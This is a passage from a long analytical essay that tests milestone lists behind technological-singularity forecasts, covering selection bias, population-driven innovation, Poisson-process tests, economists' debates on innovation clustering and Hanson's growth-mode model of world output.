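The left-hand side is the interval between two neighbouring events, so each interval is proportional to its distance from today. Like Modis's geometric bins, this produces a constant-ratio trend, here with r = 1/k and a singularity date of today. But log-uniform selection can happen before any binning, when each historian decides what to include, so it could also affect lists that nobody has sorted into bins.

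The blogger plotted the intervals between Modis's milestones against time before the present on linear axes, fitted a straight line, and reported an R² of about 0.7. Recalculating from the ages in the 2002 list gives 0.93 if one dates each interval by its older event, or 0.80 if one uses the younger event. One can learn little about technology from any of these figures, because the two oldest intervals, from the Big Bang to the Milky Way and from there to the origin of life, account for 86% of the variation.

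### Schmidhuber's halving intervals

Schmidhuber's list of halving intervals is almost a pure case of log-uniform spacing. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he counts back from 2040, and converting his 80-year lifetimes into calendar years gives these dates:

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Main events he places there |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans begin to spread from Africa |
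| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing, first high civilisations |
| 32 | 500 BC | Greek democracy and science, major Asian religions |
| 16 | 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Largest empire in history, Renaissance, Western printing, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
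| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity, germ theory |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

Schmidhuber asks readers to allow each date an error of "not much more than 10 percent". He dates Western printing to about 1444, which is 596 years before 2040 and within 7% of the required 640. But some of his other events are off by more than 10%, including the Reformation (1516) by 18% and the World Wide Web (1990) by 25%. His broad entries also make the scale easier to match. The entry for 1400 includes both the empire that stretched from Korea to Germany and the beginning of the Scientific Revolution, which gives him several centuries of events to choose from.

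Schmidhuber, who was born in 1963 and would very much like to witness 2040, warns that this wish may have led him to notice patterns that suit him and ignore others. He also raised the possibility that the halving only reflects how people remember the past. He repeated the question in an update (Schmidhuber, 2012), so he evidently didn't consider it settled.

To show how the bias might have worked in the past, Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who notes Western printing in 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If each interval is half the one before (r = 1/2), the next is 12 years, all the future intervals add up to 24 years, and history converges in 1540. Schmidhuber chose the three events himself, nearly five centuries later, so the example shows only that someone in 1525 could have drawn up such a list.

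In *Postscript Re*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) had already asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points to fit his curves. He wrote that a pessimist could start with Sputnik, continue through Apollo and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the 1990s, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. One could also draw an accelerating curve through 1776, the American Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights movement and the later movements of the 1960s, which seemed to be heading for a singularity in about 1969.

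Lanier's examples show that a motivated compiler can get either a slowdown or an acceleration from a narrow enough subject. They are a weaker objection to broad lists, particularly those by people who weren't trying to forecast anything. Log-uniform selection is a more serious problem because even a conscientious historian who only wants to cover everything could produce it.

### The replies to the selection argument

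Kurzweil argues that the straight line doesn't depend on his choice of events, because it also appears when he combines fifteen lists by different compilers. Combining lists averages out individual quirks, such as an unusual date for writing or an emphasis on dinosaurs, but it can't remove a bias that the compilers share. If all fifteen lists omit more events the further back they go, adding more lists only makes the false trend clearer. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* makes this objection, noting that the compilers are all contemporary.

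Several of those lists cover fossils or human ancestors, and their compilers had less reason to emphasize the recent past. But older bones and tools are less likely to survive, so even a list of everything anyone has found would underrepresent the distant past.

Modis concedes more than Kurzweil does. In a passage first published in 2012, he wrote that fading memory would "suffice to explain the exponential pattern" of his milestones. But he argues that people would probably not forget a handful of events of the *highest* importance over 700,000 years. He adds that his forecast depends mainly on events since the Renaissance, too short a period for people to have lost track of a major one. He also does not think that a recent milestone has gone unnoticed, because people recognised the Internet and AI at once and expected nuclear energy before it arrived.

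Good records are a reasonable answer to the objection that older events have been forgotten, but log-uniform selection doesn't require forgetting. The Reformation and Newton are well remembered, yet Modis has no milestone in the roughly three centuries between the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution, and three since about 1950. Good records of both periods don't establish whether he applied the same threshold to each.

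Recognizing an event's importance immediately doesn't help much, because the risk is that compilers will include too many recent events. Schmidhuber's entry for 2000 also included a mathematical theory of universal AI, from his own field, and he wondered whether future generations would consider it a milestone. Modis's 2025 milestones don't include it. The Internet is a much safer choice, but someone in 2300 might well regard the transistor, the Internet and AI as one event.

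Selection can't explain the whole acceleration. The interval between Modis's milestones for the Internet and AI is 28 years. If equally important events had arrived that often since the domestication of fire, there would have been about 25,000 of them, and compilers would have left out nearly all. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* refers to more than a hundred known types of tool from the period 40,000 to 30,000 years ago. It is very hard to believe that it took thousands of changes as important as the Internet to produce that toolkit. Selection better explains why the trend is so regular, why it converges so close to the compiler's own time, and perhaps why the last few intervals are so short.

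### A fixed number of person-years per innovation

The other Deep Freeze 9 post, *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006), attributes the acceleration over the last two thousand years to population growth. The blogger plotted the rate of Modis's milestones and the size of the world population on the same logarithmic chart and found that the two lines had the same slope, which meant that the rate per person had stayed constant at roughly two milestones per century for every billion people. The blogger argued that if more people produce more innovations, the acceleration can be explained without a separate process in which growing complexity produces further complexity.

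Goth's suggestion that revolutions arrive as a Poisson process in human-years relies on the same idea. *The next technological revolution could come this century* also assumes that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, and reports that each wait then shortens by the same factor in numerical simulations. The result also follows from a short derivation.

Let N be the population. If its growth rate is proportional to its size, then

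dN/dt = N²/K,

where K is a constant measured in person-years. The solution is a hyperbola:

N = K/(t* − t).

If people innovate at a constant rate a per person-year and the population is N = K/(t* − t), the event rate is aN = aK/(t* − t). This hyperbolic trend has the same singularity date, t*, as the population.

For the intervals, suppose that each innovation takes exactly H person-years, where H = 1/a. The number of person-years between two dates t₁ and t₂ is the area under the population curve:

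∫ K/(t* − t) dt = K ln[(t* − t₁)/(t* − t₂)].

Setting this equal to H gives

(t* − t₂)/(t* − t₁) = e^(−H/K).

The time remaining until t* therefore shrinks by a constant fraction with each innovation, and the intervals between innovations shrink by that same fraction. This is a constant-ratio trend with r = e^(−H/K). In Goth's version H is an average, so real intervals would scatter around the trend.

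The formula can also be used to check the blogger's estimate of two breakthroughs per century per billion people. Korotayev's hyperbola for world population reaches its singularity in 2027. The population was 2.5 billion in 1950, 77 years earlier, so K is about 193 billion person-years. The blogger's rate is equivalent to one breakthrough per 50 billion person-years, which makes r about 0.77. But the exponential that Modis fitted to his 2002 milestones has r = 0.47, which requires about 146 billion person-years per milestone, or 0.7 breakthroughs per century per billion people. The blogger's estimate therefore looks nearly three times too high for these milestones.

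Counting person-years directly gives a similar answer. The next table uses the dates of Modis's 2002 milestones, adds AI from his later list, and multiplies each interval by a rounded estimate of the average world population during it.

| Interval | Years | Average population (billions) | Person-years (billions) | Milestones per century per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero and decimals to Renaissance, 560–1461 | 901 | 0.3 | 270 | 0.4 |
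| Renaissance to steam, 1461–1775 | 314 | 0.6 | 190 | 0.5 |
| Steam to modern physics, 1775–1900 | 125 | 1.2 | 150 | 0.7 |
| Modern physics to transistor, 1900–1950 | 50 | 2.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Transistor to Internet, 1950–1995 | 45 | 4.0 | 180 | 0.6 |
| Internet to AI, 1995–2023 | 28 | 7.0 | 195 | 0.5 |

The intervals in years shrink by a factor of 32, while the intervals in person-years vary by less than a factor of three and end not far below where they started. For this list, population growth is enough to explain nearly all the acceleration since the year 560.

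Population also predicts the latest interval reasonably well. The first five intervals average about 178 billion person-years, and counting that many from 1995 puts the next milestone in 2021, two years before Modis's date for AI. The match is partly luck, since the shortest of the five intervals would have given 2011 and the longest 2032. Population still predicts the interval better than the constant-ratio trend fitted to Modis's 2025 list, which gave less than half the actual length even though the fit included that interval.

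The first reason for caution is that causation between technology and population can run in both directions. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* describes a loop that operated for most of history, in which better production created surpluses, surpluses allowed the population to grow, and a larger population innovated faster. Steam and modern medicine helped create the billions of people in the lower rows of the table. In such a loop, technology accelerates its own growth by increasing the population, even though each person is no more inventive than before.

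The second is that the explanation covers only human history, so it cannot explain the intervals between the first cells and the first mammals. The blogger accepts this and uses selection to explain the earlier milestones, but does not say how much each explanation contributes where they overlap.

Modis thinks complexity depends on how fast the population is growing, rather than on its size. His fitted curve for population growth peaks in 1997, about 25 years before his complexity curve, and he suggests that young people need about that long before they can contribute much. He says this isn't proof. His theory also fits the long-run pattern badly. If the population follows a hyperbola, the number of people added each year is K/(t* − t)², so it rises a hundredfold when the time remaining until t* falls to a tenth, while the milestone rate on the 2002 list rises only about tenfold.

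### Is innovation per head falling?

If population explains the acceleration, the number of innovations per head should stay roughly constant. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner studied innovation per head and argued that worldwide innovation might be declining. Modis was among those who debated the finding with him, and *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* calls their exchange one of the important disputes about the rate of technological growth.

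The rate per head can fall while the total rate rises. In the table, for example, the rate per head halves after the first half of the twentieth century, but the intervals in years continue to shrink. If the decline is real, it is evidence against the blogger's fixed rate per head, and stronger evidence against the idea that people become more inventive as technology accumulates.

But the last column of the table can't establish such a decline. Its peak depends on a single 50-year interval between two milestones that Modis chose. Adding one milestone between 1950 and 1995, such as the Moon landing or the personal computer, would double the rate for that period and put it above the peak. Any count of innovations has a similar problem. The true decline is steeper than the count suggests if compilers overrate recent events, but there may be no decline if the importance of recent work takes decades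 to become clear.

### Why the explanations are hard to separate

The number of events per year on a list is the product of three things:

listed events per year = people × innovations per person per year × share of innovations that compilers list.

Population growth, greater inventiveness per person and selection that favors recent innovations can each raise the listed rate, and the list shows only their combined effect. Since the interval that began in 560, the listed rate has risen 32-fold and the average population about 23-fold, so the product of inventiveness per person and the share of innovations listed has risen by only about 40%. If that share stayed the same, people have become 40% more inventive. But if compilers are ten times as likely to list a recent innovation as a medieval one, people are only about a seventh as inventive as they were.

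Attributing more of the acceleration to one explanation therefore leaves less for the others. We can't determine the split from the shape of the curve, because population growth alone can produce a hyperbola, and so can log-uniform selection from a history in which nothing speeds up. A mixture of the two can also produce one. If the population and the share of events that were listed had each grown in proportion to 1/√(t* − t), their product would be the same hyperbola. Korotayev's exponents of almost exactly 1 apply only to the product.

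Lists compiled in earlier centuries would provide the most direct test of selection. Suppose a compiler in 1800 spread events log-uniformly with r = 1/2, so that each was twice as old as the one before, and started with an event five years old, the age of the Internet in Modis's list, which counts back from 2000. The events would fall in 1795, 1790, 1780, 1760, 1720, 1640 and 1480. Modis's 2002 list has only one milestone in the same period, the steam engine. The 1800 list would also converge on 1800, whereas a list that recorded a real acceleration with a constant threshold should converge on roughly the same date as Modis's.

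Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 and the chart that Kelly, on The Technium, imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing are both invented, so neither is evidence. A proper test would use universal histories and chronologies published in, say, 1600, 1700, 1800 and 1900. It would need care, because a compiler who thought the world was 6,000 years old had a much shorter period to fill and may have cared more about kings and prophets than about tools. Successive editions of one encyclopedia would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could check whether each new edition shortens its account of the century before last.

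Lists compiled long ago can't show whether innovation accelerated because the population grew or because innovations per person increased, since both explanations concern what happened rather than who compiled the list. Comparing regions that had little contact with each other would be more useful. If population growth explains the acceleration, a region with ten times as many people should have produced innovations about ten times as fast.

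Slower population growth offers another test, which began when world population fell below its hyperbolic trend in the early 1970s. *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* predicted that the rate of breakthroughs would slow as a result. A population that stops growing should still produce innovations, but at a steady pace. The next table compares this forecast with the others for the milestones after AI. The population row assumes 180 billion person-years per milestone, Modis's projection of 9 billion people in 2040, and an eventual population of 10 billion.

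| Explanation | Milestones after AI |
|---|---|
| Constant-ratio trend | 2028, 2031, 2032, with infinitely many by 2033 |
| Population growth | 2044, 2063, 2081, then one every 18 years |
| Modis's logistic trend (major milestones) | 2050, 2085, 2142 |
| Log-uniform selection | No fixed dates; a list compiled in 2100 converges on about 2100 |

The constant-ratio trend will be testable first. Population growth and the logistic trend give similar dates for the next milestone, so telling them apart may take until late this century. An ageing population could complicate the comparison. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* predicts that ageing will speed up technology after the 2030s and then slow it towards the end of the century, so the number of innovations per head may not stay constant even if population size drove the earlier trend.

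The forward test has the same weakness as the original lists, because somebody has to decide which events after 2023 are as important as the Renaissance. People living through those events will be tempted to count too many. Forecasters could reduce the problem by writing down now what would qualify as the next milestone.

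## Statistical tests for series of innovations

An apparent trend in 14 dates could also be chance, and none of the fits or explanations so far tests this. Statisticians test it by treating the event list as a point process, a model of when events occur, and calculating how often a model with no trend would produce dates like those listed. This avoids the problems with R². Economists have debated major innovations in these terms since the 1970s, using far longer lists than those of Modis or Panov.

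### Testing for a constant rate

The usual null hypothesis is a Poisson process with a constant rate λ. In any short stretch of time, the chance of an event is λ times the length of the stretch, whatever happened before. The probability of exactly k events in a period of length T is

P(k) = e^(−λT)(λT)^k/k!,

and the mean and variance of the count are both λT.

Events in such a process are less evenly spaced than most people expect. If they average one per century, about 10% of the intervals are shorter than ten years and 5% are longer than three centuries. A burst of inventions or a long lull is therefore weak evidence that the underlying rate has changed.

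The Laplace test looks for events crowding towards one end of the period. If the rate is constant and n events occur between time 0 and time T, each event is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period. A single event time then averages T/2 with a variance of T²/12, so the mean of n event times has a standard deviation of T/√(12n). The test statistic counts how many of these standard deviations separate the actual mean from T/2:

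U = (mean event time − T/2)/(T/√(12n)).

U is positive if events cluster towards the end of the period. If events occur at a constant rate, U falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

For Modis's 14 milestones of 2025, let the domestication of fire be time zero and let the observation end in 2026, so that T is 700,026 years. The other 13 milestones have a mean time of 664,593 years after fire, and the standard deviation is 56,047 years. So

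U = (664,593 − 350,013)/56,047 ≈ 5.6.

The largest possible value of U for 13 events is √39, or about 6.2, reached only if all of them happen at the end of the observation period. Under a constant rate, the exact probability of a U as high as the observed one is below one in a trillion. If the observation period instead ends with AI in 2023, AI no longer counts as a random event, and U is 5.3. Either way, the milestones did not come from a process with a constant rate.

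### Testing for log-uniform selection

Rejecting a constant rate is not evidence against log-uniform selection, because such selection also produces a high U. The 14 milestones in the earlier simulation came from a history with no acceleration, yet they give a U of 5.2. If a compiler picked 13 events log-uniformly from ages between 3 and 700,000 years, U would average about 5.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Modis's U of 5.6 is within one standard deviation of that average.

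A useful test has to make log-uniform selection the null hypothesis. Log-uniform selection means a constant rate on a logarithmic scale of ages, so we can run the Laplace test on that scale. Let A be the age of the oldest event, a the age of the youngest, and n the number of events between them. Then

U_log = [(ln A + ln a)/2 − mean of ln(age)]/[(ln A − ln a)/√(12n)].

A clearly positive U_log would mean that events crowd towards the present even more than log-uniform selection implies, and a clearly negative one would mean that they crowd less. For Modis's list, with 12 milestones between fire and AI and ages counted from 2026, U_log is −0.4. Counting from 2000 and dropping AI also gives −0.4. Neither value is close to statistically significant, so the list gives no reason to reject log-uniform selection.

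Passing the test doesn't confirm selection either, because a real hyperbola would also pass if its singularity date were close to the compiler's time. Lists compiled in earlier centuries could distinguish the two explanations. On a list compiled in 1800, U_log should be near zero under log-uniform selection, but negative if the compiler used a constant threshold and the true rate followed a hyperbola with a singularity around 2030.

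### Fitting a rate that changes

Once we reject a constant rate, we need a model in which the rate λ(t) varies with time. The textbook chapter *Conditional Intensity Models* starts with λ(t) = α + βt, but if β is negative, the rate eventually falls below zero, which is meaningless. Modelling the logarithm of the rate keeps the rate positive.

Whichever curve one chooses, maximum likelihood sets its constants to the values that make the observed dates most probable. For a Poisson process observed from 0 to T, the logarithm of the likelihood is

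ln L = Σ ln λ(tᵢ) − ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt.

The sum is large when the curve is high at the times of the events. The integral is the total number of events the curve predicts, so raising the curve everywhere doesn't help. For a constant rate, the best value is n/T.

The next table gives the results for Modis's milestones, again with fire as time zero. These are recalculations from his dates.

| Rate since the domestication of fire | Fitted constants | ln L |
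|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | −154.6 |
| Exponential growth in calendar time | 2 | −128.8 |
| Hyperbola, best singularity date (2034) | 2 | −106.0 |
| Hyperbola, singularity date fixed at 2027 | 1 | −106.8 |

When one model is a special case of another with one more constant, twice the difference in ln L shows whether the extra constant improves the fit by more than chance would. If the constant is unnecessary, this figure exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A constant rate is a hyperbola with its singularity infinitely far away, and the figure for a hyperbola with its singularity in 2034 against a constant rate is 97. The exponential and the hyperbola have the same number of constants, so we can compare their likelihoods directly, and the dates are about eight billion times as probable under the hyperbola.

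The last row represents log-uniform selection, which converges on the compiler's present. It uses 2027 because the rate can't become infinite before the observation ends. Fitting the singularity date freely raises the figure by only 1.6 over this row, well short of 3.84. The likelihood therefore favours a hyperbola very strongly, but it can't distinguish a real singularity in 2034 from a compiler's choice to spread events evenly over a logarithmic scale.

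It also shows how uncertain the date is, since the same 5% standard would not reject any singularity date from 2026 to about 2118.

Boswell (1966), in *Estimating and Testing Trend in a Stochastic Process of Poisson Type*, derived the maximum-likelihood rate of events without choosing a curve. He assumed only that the rate never falls and never exceeds some ceiling. With as few events as Modis lists, a method this flexible just repeats the data. No interval on the list is longer than the one before, so below the ceiling the estimated rate is one divided by each interval.

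### Do major innovations come in clusters?

A rising rate is separate from clustering, because innovations could come in bursts around a rising or flat trend. Economists have studied clustering in much more detail than futurists have, because of a theory about the economy.

In *Business Cycles* (1939), Joseph Schumpeter described industrial capitalism as a series of waves, each lasting about 50 years. Radical innovations such as railways started each upswing, and growth slowed as their effects ran out. Simon Kuznets replied in a 1940 review that Schumpeter had neither shown that radical innovations clustered nor explained why they should. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, adds that Schumpeter never claimed that *unrelated* radical innovations cluster in time, although that is the claim economists later tested.

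Gerhard Mensch made the best-known early case that innovations cluster in 1975. He listed "basic" innovations, the kind that create new industries, and found that they bunched in depressions. He argued that this happened because firms take risks on radical technology only when their existing products stop making money. Clark, Freeman and Soete objected that he had relied, somewhat arbitrarily, on case studies that were never meant to be a representative sample. The case studies also dealt more with inventions than with innovations, which are the first commercial uses of inventions.

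Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, accepted much of this criticism but defended a modified claim that innovations came in broad waves, which began some 10 to 15 years before the economic waves. To reduce the influence of any one compiler, he combined lists by Mensch (133 entries), Jacob van Duijn (158), and Haustein and Neuwirth (170). He counted an innovation three times if it was on all three lists, as a rough measure of its importance. He kept the compilers' dates, even where they had dated different events. For the steamship, for instance, one source might use the first commercial success and another the first Atlantic crossing.

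Kleinknecht took periods of fast and slow economic growth from his previous work, moved them 12 years earlier, and compared the average number of innovations per year in neighbouring periods. The differences were statistically significant from 1861 onwards. He found very little sign of waves before the mid-nineteenth century.

His results for Haustein and Neuwirth's list alone are easier to check, because no innovation appears there more than once. They imply the following totals:

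| Period | Expected innovation | Innovations | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861–1881 | Weak | 18 | 0.86 |
| 1881–1901 | Strong | 37 | 1.76 |
| 1901–1927 | Weak | 22 | 0.81 |
| 1927–1962 | Strong | 52 | 1.44 |

If the periods had been fixed in advance, a Poisson process with a constant rate would produce differences this large only about 0.6% of the time. That is fairly good evidence of waves, but it depends heavily on how the periods were chosen. Silverberg and Lehnert argued in 1993 that dividing a series this way can pick out stretches that happened to be above or below average. Kleinknecht could answer that he took his boundaries from data on economic growth, and that a lead of 10 or 15 years gave much the same result as one of 12. But Solomou applied Mensch's periods to van Duijn's list and found an almost perfectly random pattern.

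Kleinknecht's strongest support comes from a collection of about 1,000 breakthrough patents for 363 items, which Baker compiled independently of the other lists. The periods from 1881 to 1962 differ in the expected direction there too. However, this result covers only product patents, and Kleinknecht acknowledges that process patents follow a different pattern.

### Poisson regressions on a merged series

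Another problem with the early tests is that Kleinknecht and Solomou used methods designed for normally distributed data, but yearly counts of basic innovations are mostly zero, one or two. Silverberg points out that the correct model of "no clustering" is a Poisson process. Its rate must be allowed to rise, because all the longer series have an obvious upward trend.

Silverberg and Verspagen (2000), in *Breaking the Waves*, built a new series to deal with both points. They merged van Duijn's list with Haustein and Neuwirth's, counted each innovation once, and used the earliest date where the lists disagreed. They then applied Poisson regression, in which the count for year t has a Poisson distribution with mean

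μₜ = exp(α₀ + α₁t + α₂t² + …).

Researchers have defined clustering in several ways. The weakest definition is overdispersion, in which counts of innovations vary more than expected from a Poisson process. A stricter one is persistence, in which a burst of innovations makes further innovations more likely in the following years. Another is periodicity, in which bursts return at regular intervals, as they should if they drive a 50-year economic cycle.

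A trend can easily be mistaken for overdispersion. In *Cycles in basic innovations*, de Groot and Franses (2005) used the same merged series for the 213 years from 1764 to 1976, with yearly counts between 0 and 8. They estimated α₁ at 0.0105, or growth of about 1% a year, which takes the rate from roughly 0.3 innovations a year to 2.8. Pooling all 213 counts and ignoring this trend would give a variance about 1.4 times the mean, even if each year's count were Poisson.

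Silverberg and Lehnert had already estimated growth of between 0.5% and 1% a year, depending on the series, and found that some overdispersion remained after they removed the trend. To model it, Silverberg and Verspagen used the negative binomial distribution. This is what results if the Poisson mean in each year is multiplied by a random factor with an average of 1 and a variance of a (drawn from a gamma distribution). The variance of the count is then

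μ + aμ².

For example, if μ is 2 and a is 0.25, the variance is 3 instead of 2. When a is zero, the model reduces to a Poisson process, so a likelihood-ratio test can compare the two. (Because a can't be negative, the usual p-value should be halved.)

The negative binomial with a quadratic trend fitted significantly better than a pure Poisson model, even one with a more complicated trend. But none of the tests found persistence or periodicity. Innovations bunched together more than they would by chance, but a burst in one decade didn't help predict the next. Silverberg and Verspagen concluded that those who attribute long waves to clusters of innovations "have stretched the statistical evidence too far".

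Long waves in the economy may not require innovations to cluster. Silverberg and Lehnert built an economic model in which innovations arrive at a constant Poisson rate and spread gradually as firms invest in new equipment. The model produced strong fluctuations lasting 40 to 60 years, although they were not strictly regular.

### Five cycles in the same data

de Groot and Franses reached a very different conclusion from the merged series. They added cycles to the Poisson regression:

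μₜ = exp(α₀ + α₁t + Σ[β₁ᵢ sin(2πt/Cᵢ) + β₂ᵢ cos(2πt/Cᵢ)]),

where Cᵢ is the length of cycle i in years. They first ran 66 regressions, each with one trial length, and looked for the lengths that fitted best. These were 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. They then put all five into a single model and reported that the series has cycles of these lengths.

The individual results are less convincing. Two of the five cycles, those of 13 years (p = 0.11) and 34 years (p = 0.34), are not statistically significant even before correcting for the search through 66 lengths. The uncorrected p-values for the others are 0.0082 (5 years), 0.0046 (24 years) and 0.0001 (61 years). A simple correction multiplies each p-value by 66, which leaves only the 61-year cycle significant, at 0.007. Some correction is necessary, but this one is too harsh because cycles of neighbouring lengths are nearly the same.

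Overdispersion weakens the results further. As LibreTexts' *Overdispersion* explains, ignoring it makes standard errors too small and p-values misleading. Each cycle here has two constants, so if the variance is φ times the mean, a p-value of p becomes about p^(1/φ). If φ were 1.5, the p-value for the 61-year cycle would rise from 0.0001 to 0.002, and to 0.14 after multiplying by 66. Real cycles would cause some of the extra variation, so this may also overcorrect. In addition, the regression assumes steady exponential growth, but Silverberg and Verspagen found that the trend is curved. The 61-year cycle fits into the data only three and a half times, so it could be absorbing some of that curvature.

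The timing of the cycles also fits the theory badly. De Groot and Franses expected innovations to peak when the economy was at its lowest. That happened from 1883 onwards, but between 1750 and 1850 innovation and the economy reached their low points together. They call this reversal surprising and leave it for further research.

Kleinknecht and van der Panne (2006), in *Who was right?*, tested series from several authors and argued for rehabilitating Schumpeter's clusters. Silverberg and Verspagen also find that innovations bunch, but the two sides disagree about whether the bunches form waves with a common cause. Kleinknecht himself wrote in 1987 that there were too few waves for any quantitative test to prove that they recur regularly, and that the proof would have to come from a convincing theory. So far, there is good evidence that innovations bunch irregularly, but not that they come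 in cycles.

### How regrouping changes dispersion

Even irregular bunching may come partly from the compilers. Suppose the underlying innovations follow a Poisson process, but a compiler enters each one as K separate items in the same year, where K varies from case to case. The ratio of variance to mean is then

E[K²]/E[K],

where E denotes an average. If a third of the innovations become three entries each and the rest one, the ratio is (11/3)/(5/3), or 2.2. Splitting alone has more than doubled the variance relative to the mean.

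Kleinknecht's weighting has this effect. His three lists have 461 entries for what appear to be 311 different innovations. If the repeated entries for each innovation fell in the same year, the ratio would be between about 1.7 and 2.0, depending on how many innovations appear in two lists and how many in all three. The repeated entries often fall a few years apart, which is worse for his test because it estimates uncertainty from year-to-year variation and so misses some of the duplication.

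Silverberg and Verspagen counted each innovation once, which removes duplicates but still allows related inventions to be listed separately. Silverberg describes the economist Carlota Perez's view that innovations belong to larger technological systems, such as the electrical one that developed between the 1870s and 1900. Listing the parts of that system separately, instead of entering "electricity" once as Modis and Panov do, will produce a cluster in the late nineteenth century.

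Merging can make a list *more* regular than a Poisson process. On a logarithmic scale of ages, the 11 milestones between fire and the Internet on Modis's list divide the range into 12 gaps. The smallest, between modern physics and the transistor, takes up a share x = 0.047 of the range. If the 11 milestones had fallen at random on this scale, the probability of having no smaller gap would be

(1 − 12x)¹¹,

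or about 1 in 8,500. Merging explains this easily, because two events that fell much closer together would usually have become one milestone. Modis's list therefore isn't a Poisson process even in logarithmic time, and tests that assume one, including the likelihood comparison above, give only rough probabilities.

Shortening a list at random also hides clustering. If the full list has a variance-to-mean ratio of D and a compiler keeps a random fraction p of the events, the shorter list has a ratio of 1 + p(D − 1). Keeping one event in ten from a list with a ratio of 2 leaves a ratio of 1.1, which is very hard to distinguish from 1. Choosing events by importance can have a different effect. *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology*, by Silverberg and Verspagen, introduced a model of technological change in which clustering is stronger among the more radical innovations.

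### What 10 to 30 events can show

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. The next table gives the approximate power of the Laplace test when the rate grows exponentially by a factor of two or ten over the period. The figures are for a one-sided test that wrongly reports acceleration 5% of the time when the rate is constant.

| Events | Rate doubles | Rate rises tenfold |
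|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 63% |
| 30 | 29% | 97% |
| 200 | 88% | Nearly 100% |

With 10 events, the test would miss a doubling of the rate about six times out of seven. With 30 events, slightly more than in Modis's 2002 list, it would still miss the doubling more than half the time.

Modis's full list gives such a clear result only because the rate of milestones rises more than 10,000-fold. The recent milestones, which matter most for the forecast, give much weaker results. If the test starts at the Renaissance, five milestones remain and U is 2.5. If it starts at the Industrial Revolution, four remain and U is 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. So the test can't rule out a constant rate since 1800 from these milestones alone, let alone show whether an acceleration is giving way to a slowdown. For example, the constant-ratio trend put the interval between the Internet and AI at about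 13 years. The actual interval was 28 years, but a Poisson process with a mean interval of 13 years produces one at least that long about 12% of the time.

Tests for clustering need even more data. If a compiler sorts events into ten equal periods, the variance of the counts has to exceed their mean by about 88% to be significant at the 5% level. With 213 yearly counts and no trend, an excess of about 17% is enough. This is why economists could establish overdispersion in basic innovations, which a list of 14 milestones is too short to show.

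### Simulating the compiler

The most direct way to deal with selection and merging is to include them in the null hypothesis. A researcher can do this by simulation:

1. Generate an artificial history from the hypothesis under test, such as a constant rate of innovation per person. Give each event an importance drawn from a highly skewed distribution, which is what real innovations appear to have.
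2. Select events as the compiler did, for example by taking the most important ones in each stretch of a logarithmic scale.
3. Merge and date them by the compiler's rules.
4. Calculate the test statistic, such as U or the gain in likelihood from an extra constant.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial lists with a statistic at least as extreme as the real one.

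Accounting for how events were selected can change a test's result completely. Modis's U of 5.6 is almost impossible under a constant rate, but about three in ten lists of 13 events selected log-uniformly would have a U at least that high.

The same approach would settle much of the argument about cycles. A researcher could generate series with a curved trend and random bunching but no cycles, search each series for cycles of all 66 lengths, and record the best fit. The 61-year cycle would be credible if hardly any of these series produced a fit as good. Varying how often the simulated compiler splits related inventions would also show how much of the overdispersion could come from splitting.

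The reliability of a simulation depends on how accurately it models the way the compiler chose events. Selection by geometric bins is easy to program, but many compilers choose events by judgement and don't state a rule that a simulation could follow. For their lists, the researcher has to try several plausible rules and report how much the p-value changes.

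## Growth data in place of event lists

A forecaster who uses world output instead of an event list does not have to simulate how a compiler chooses events. Output is one quantity in one unit, so nobody has to decide whether printing and the voyages to the New World are one event or two. It also provides the independent measure of size that Modis lacked, because a doubling of output is the same proportional change in 3000 BC as in 1950.

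Hanson divides the history of output into a few phases of steady growth. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead models growth as accelerating continuously.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson takes most of his figures from the economist Brad De Long and has 54 estimates of world output between 2 million BC and 2000. He models output as a sum of parts, each growing at its own constant rate:

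output = A₁·2^(t/D₁) + A₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

Here t is time in years, Dᵢ is the doubling time of a part and Aᵢ is its size at time zero. A fast-growing part can start so small that it makes no visible difference for thousands of years. Once it overtakes the slower parts, it determines how fast the whole economy grows. Hanson calls each part a growth mode and dates the transition to when the faster mode overtakes the slower ones.

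A plain sum assumes that the old and new economies don't affect each other. Hanson prefers a second version, which uses a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula to combine an old mode x with a new mode y:

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

When a is 1, this is the plain sum. A higher value makes the switch more abrupt, and a value close to 0 spreads it over centuries. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For industry he estimates 0.094, which makes sense if better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farms.

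| Mode | Doubling time, four-part sum | Largest part from | Doubling time, three-mode CES | Largest part from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the CES version, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry grows about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson also measures how much growth each mode added by comparing output at the end of the mode with what the earlier modes alone would have produced. Hunting added 8.9 doublings (about 480-fold growth), farming 7.6 (about 190-fold) and industry at least 9.2 so far.

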